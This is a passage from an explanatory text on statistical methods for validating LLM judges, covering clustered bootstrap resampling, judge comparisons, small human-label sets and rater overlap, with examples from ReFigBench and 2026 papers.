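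The bootstrap should resample prompts, with all their pairs, instead of individual pairs. Pairs from the same prompt share answers, so one bad score can affect several of them, as Fooled's score for C did. Suppose a judge orders 80% of pairs correctly on 100 prompts with six pairs each. The interval would be about ±3 points if the 600 pairs were independent, but about ±5 points if correctness had a correlation of 0.3 between pairs from the same prompt.

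Clustering doesn't always widen the interval much. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Its judge agreed with 72.4% of 2,990 human preferences, and resampling the source tasks gave an interval of 70.7% to 74.1%. Treating every preference as independent would have given almost the same interval, 70.8% to 74.0%.

To compare two judges, the evaluator should calculate the difference between them on each resampled set, because both judges agree more closely with the reference when a sample contains more easy prompts. Resampling prompts doesn't capture randomness in a judge's replies, so the evaluator has to run each judge more than once to measure it.

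Small sets of human labels leave a lot of uncertainty. With 30 labelled answers, an observed correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels per condition to correct a judge's scores, and its software does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15. It also advises choosing the labelled items at random and tuning the judge's prompt on different items.

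A large set of human labels can still give a poor estimate of how well people agree with one another. Suppose an evaluator can compare the judge with human labels on 1,000 items, but any two raters have only 50 items in common. If two raters agree on 70% of their shared items, the confidence interval is about ±13 points, so a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time could agree with them more or less often than they agree with each other. *ReFigBench* found that its judge agreed with individual annotators more often than they agreed with each other, but only 154 pairs had more than one annotator. The agreement rate between annotators is therefore uncertain by about 7 or 8 points either way.

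According to SnipVote's AI-written summary of *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), when pairs of raters had 5% of their labels in common, evaluators would make the wrong decision about deploying a judge 25% of the time and pick the wrong one as the best of ten judges 65% of the time. The recommended overlap is about 25%, though a judge close to the pass mark may need more. Spreading the shared items across informative categories, instead of choosing them at random, can halve the number of good judges that evaluators wrongly reject.
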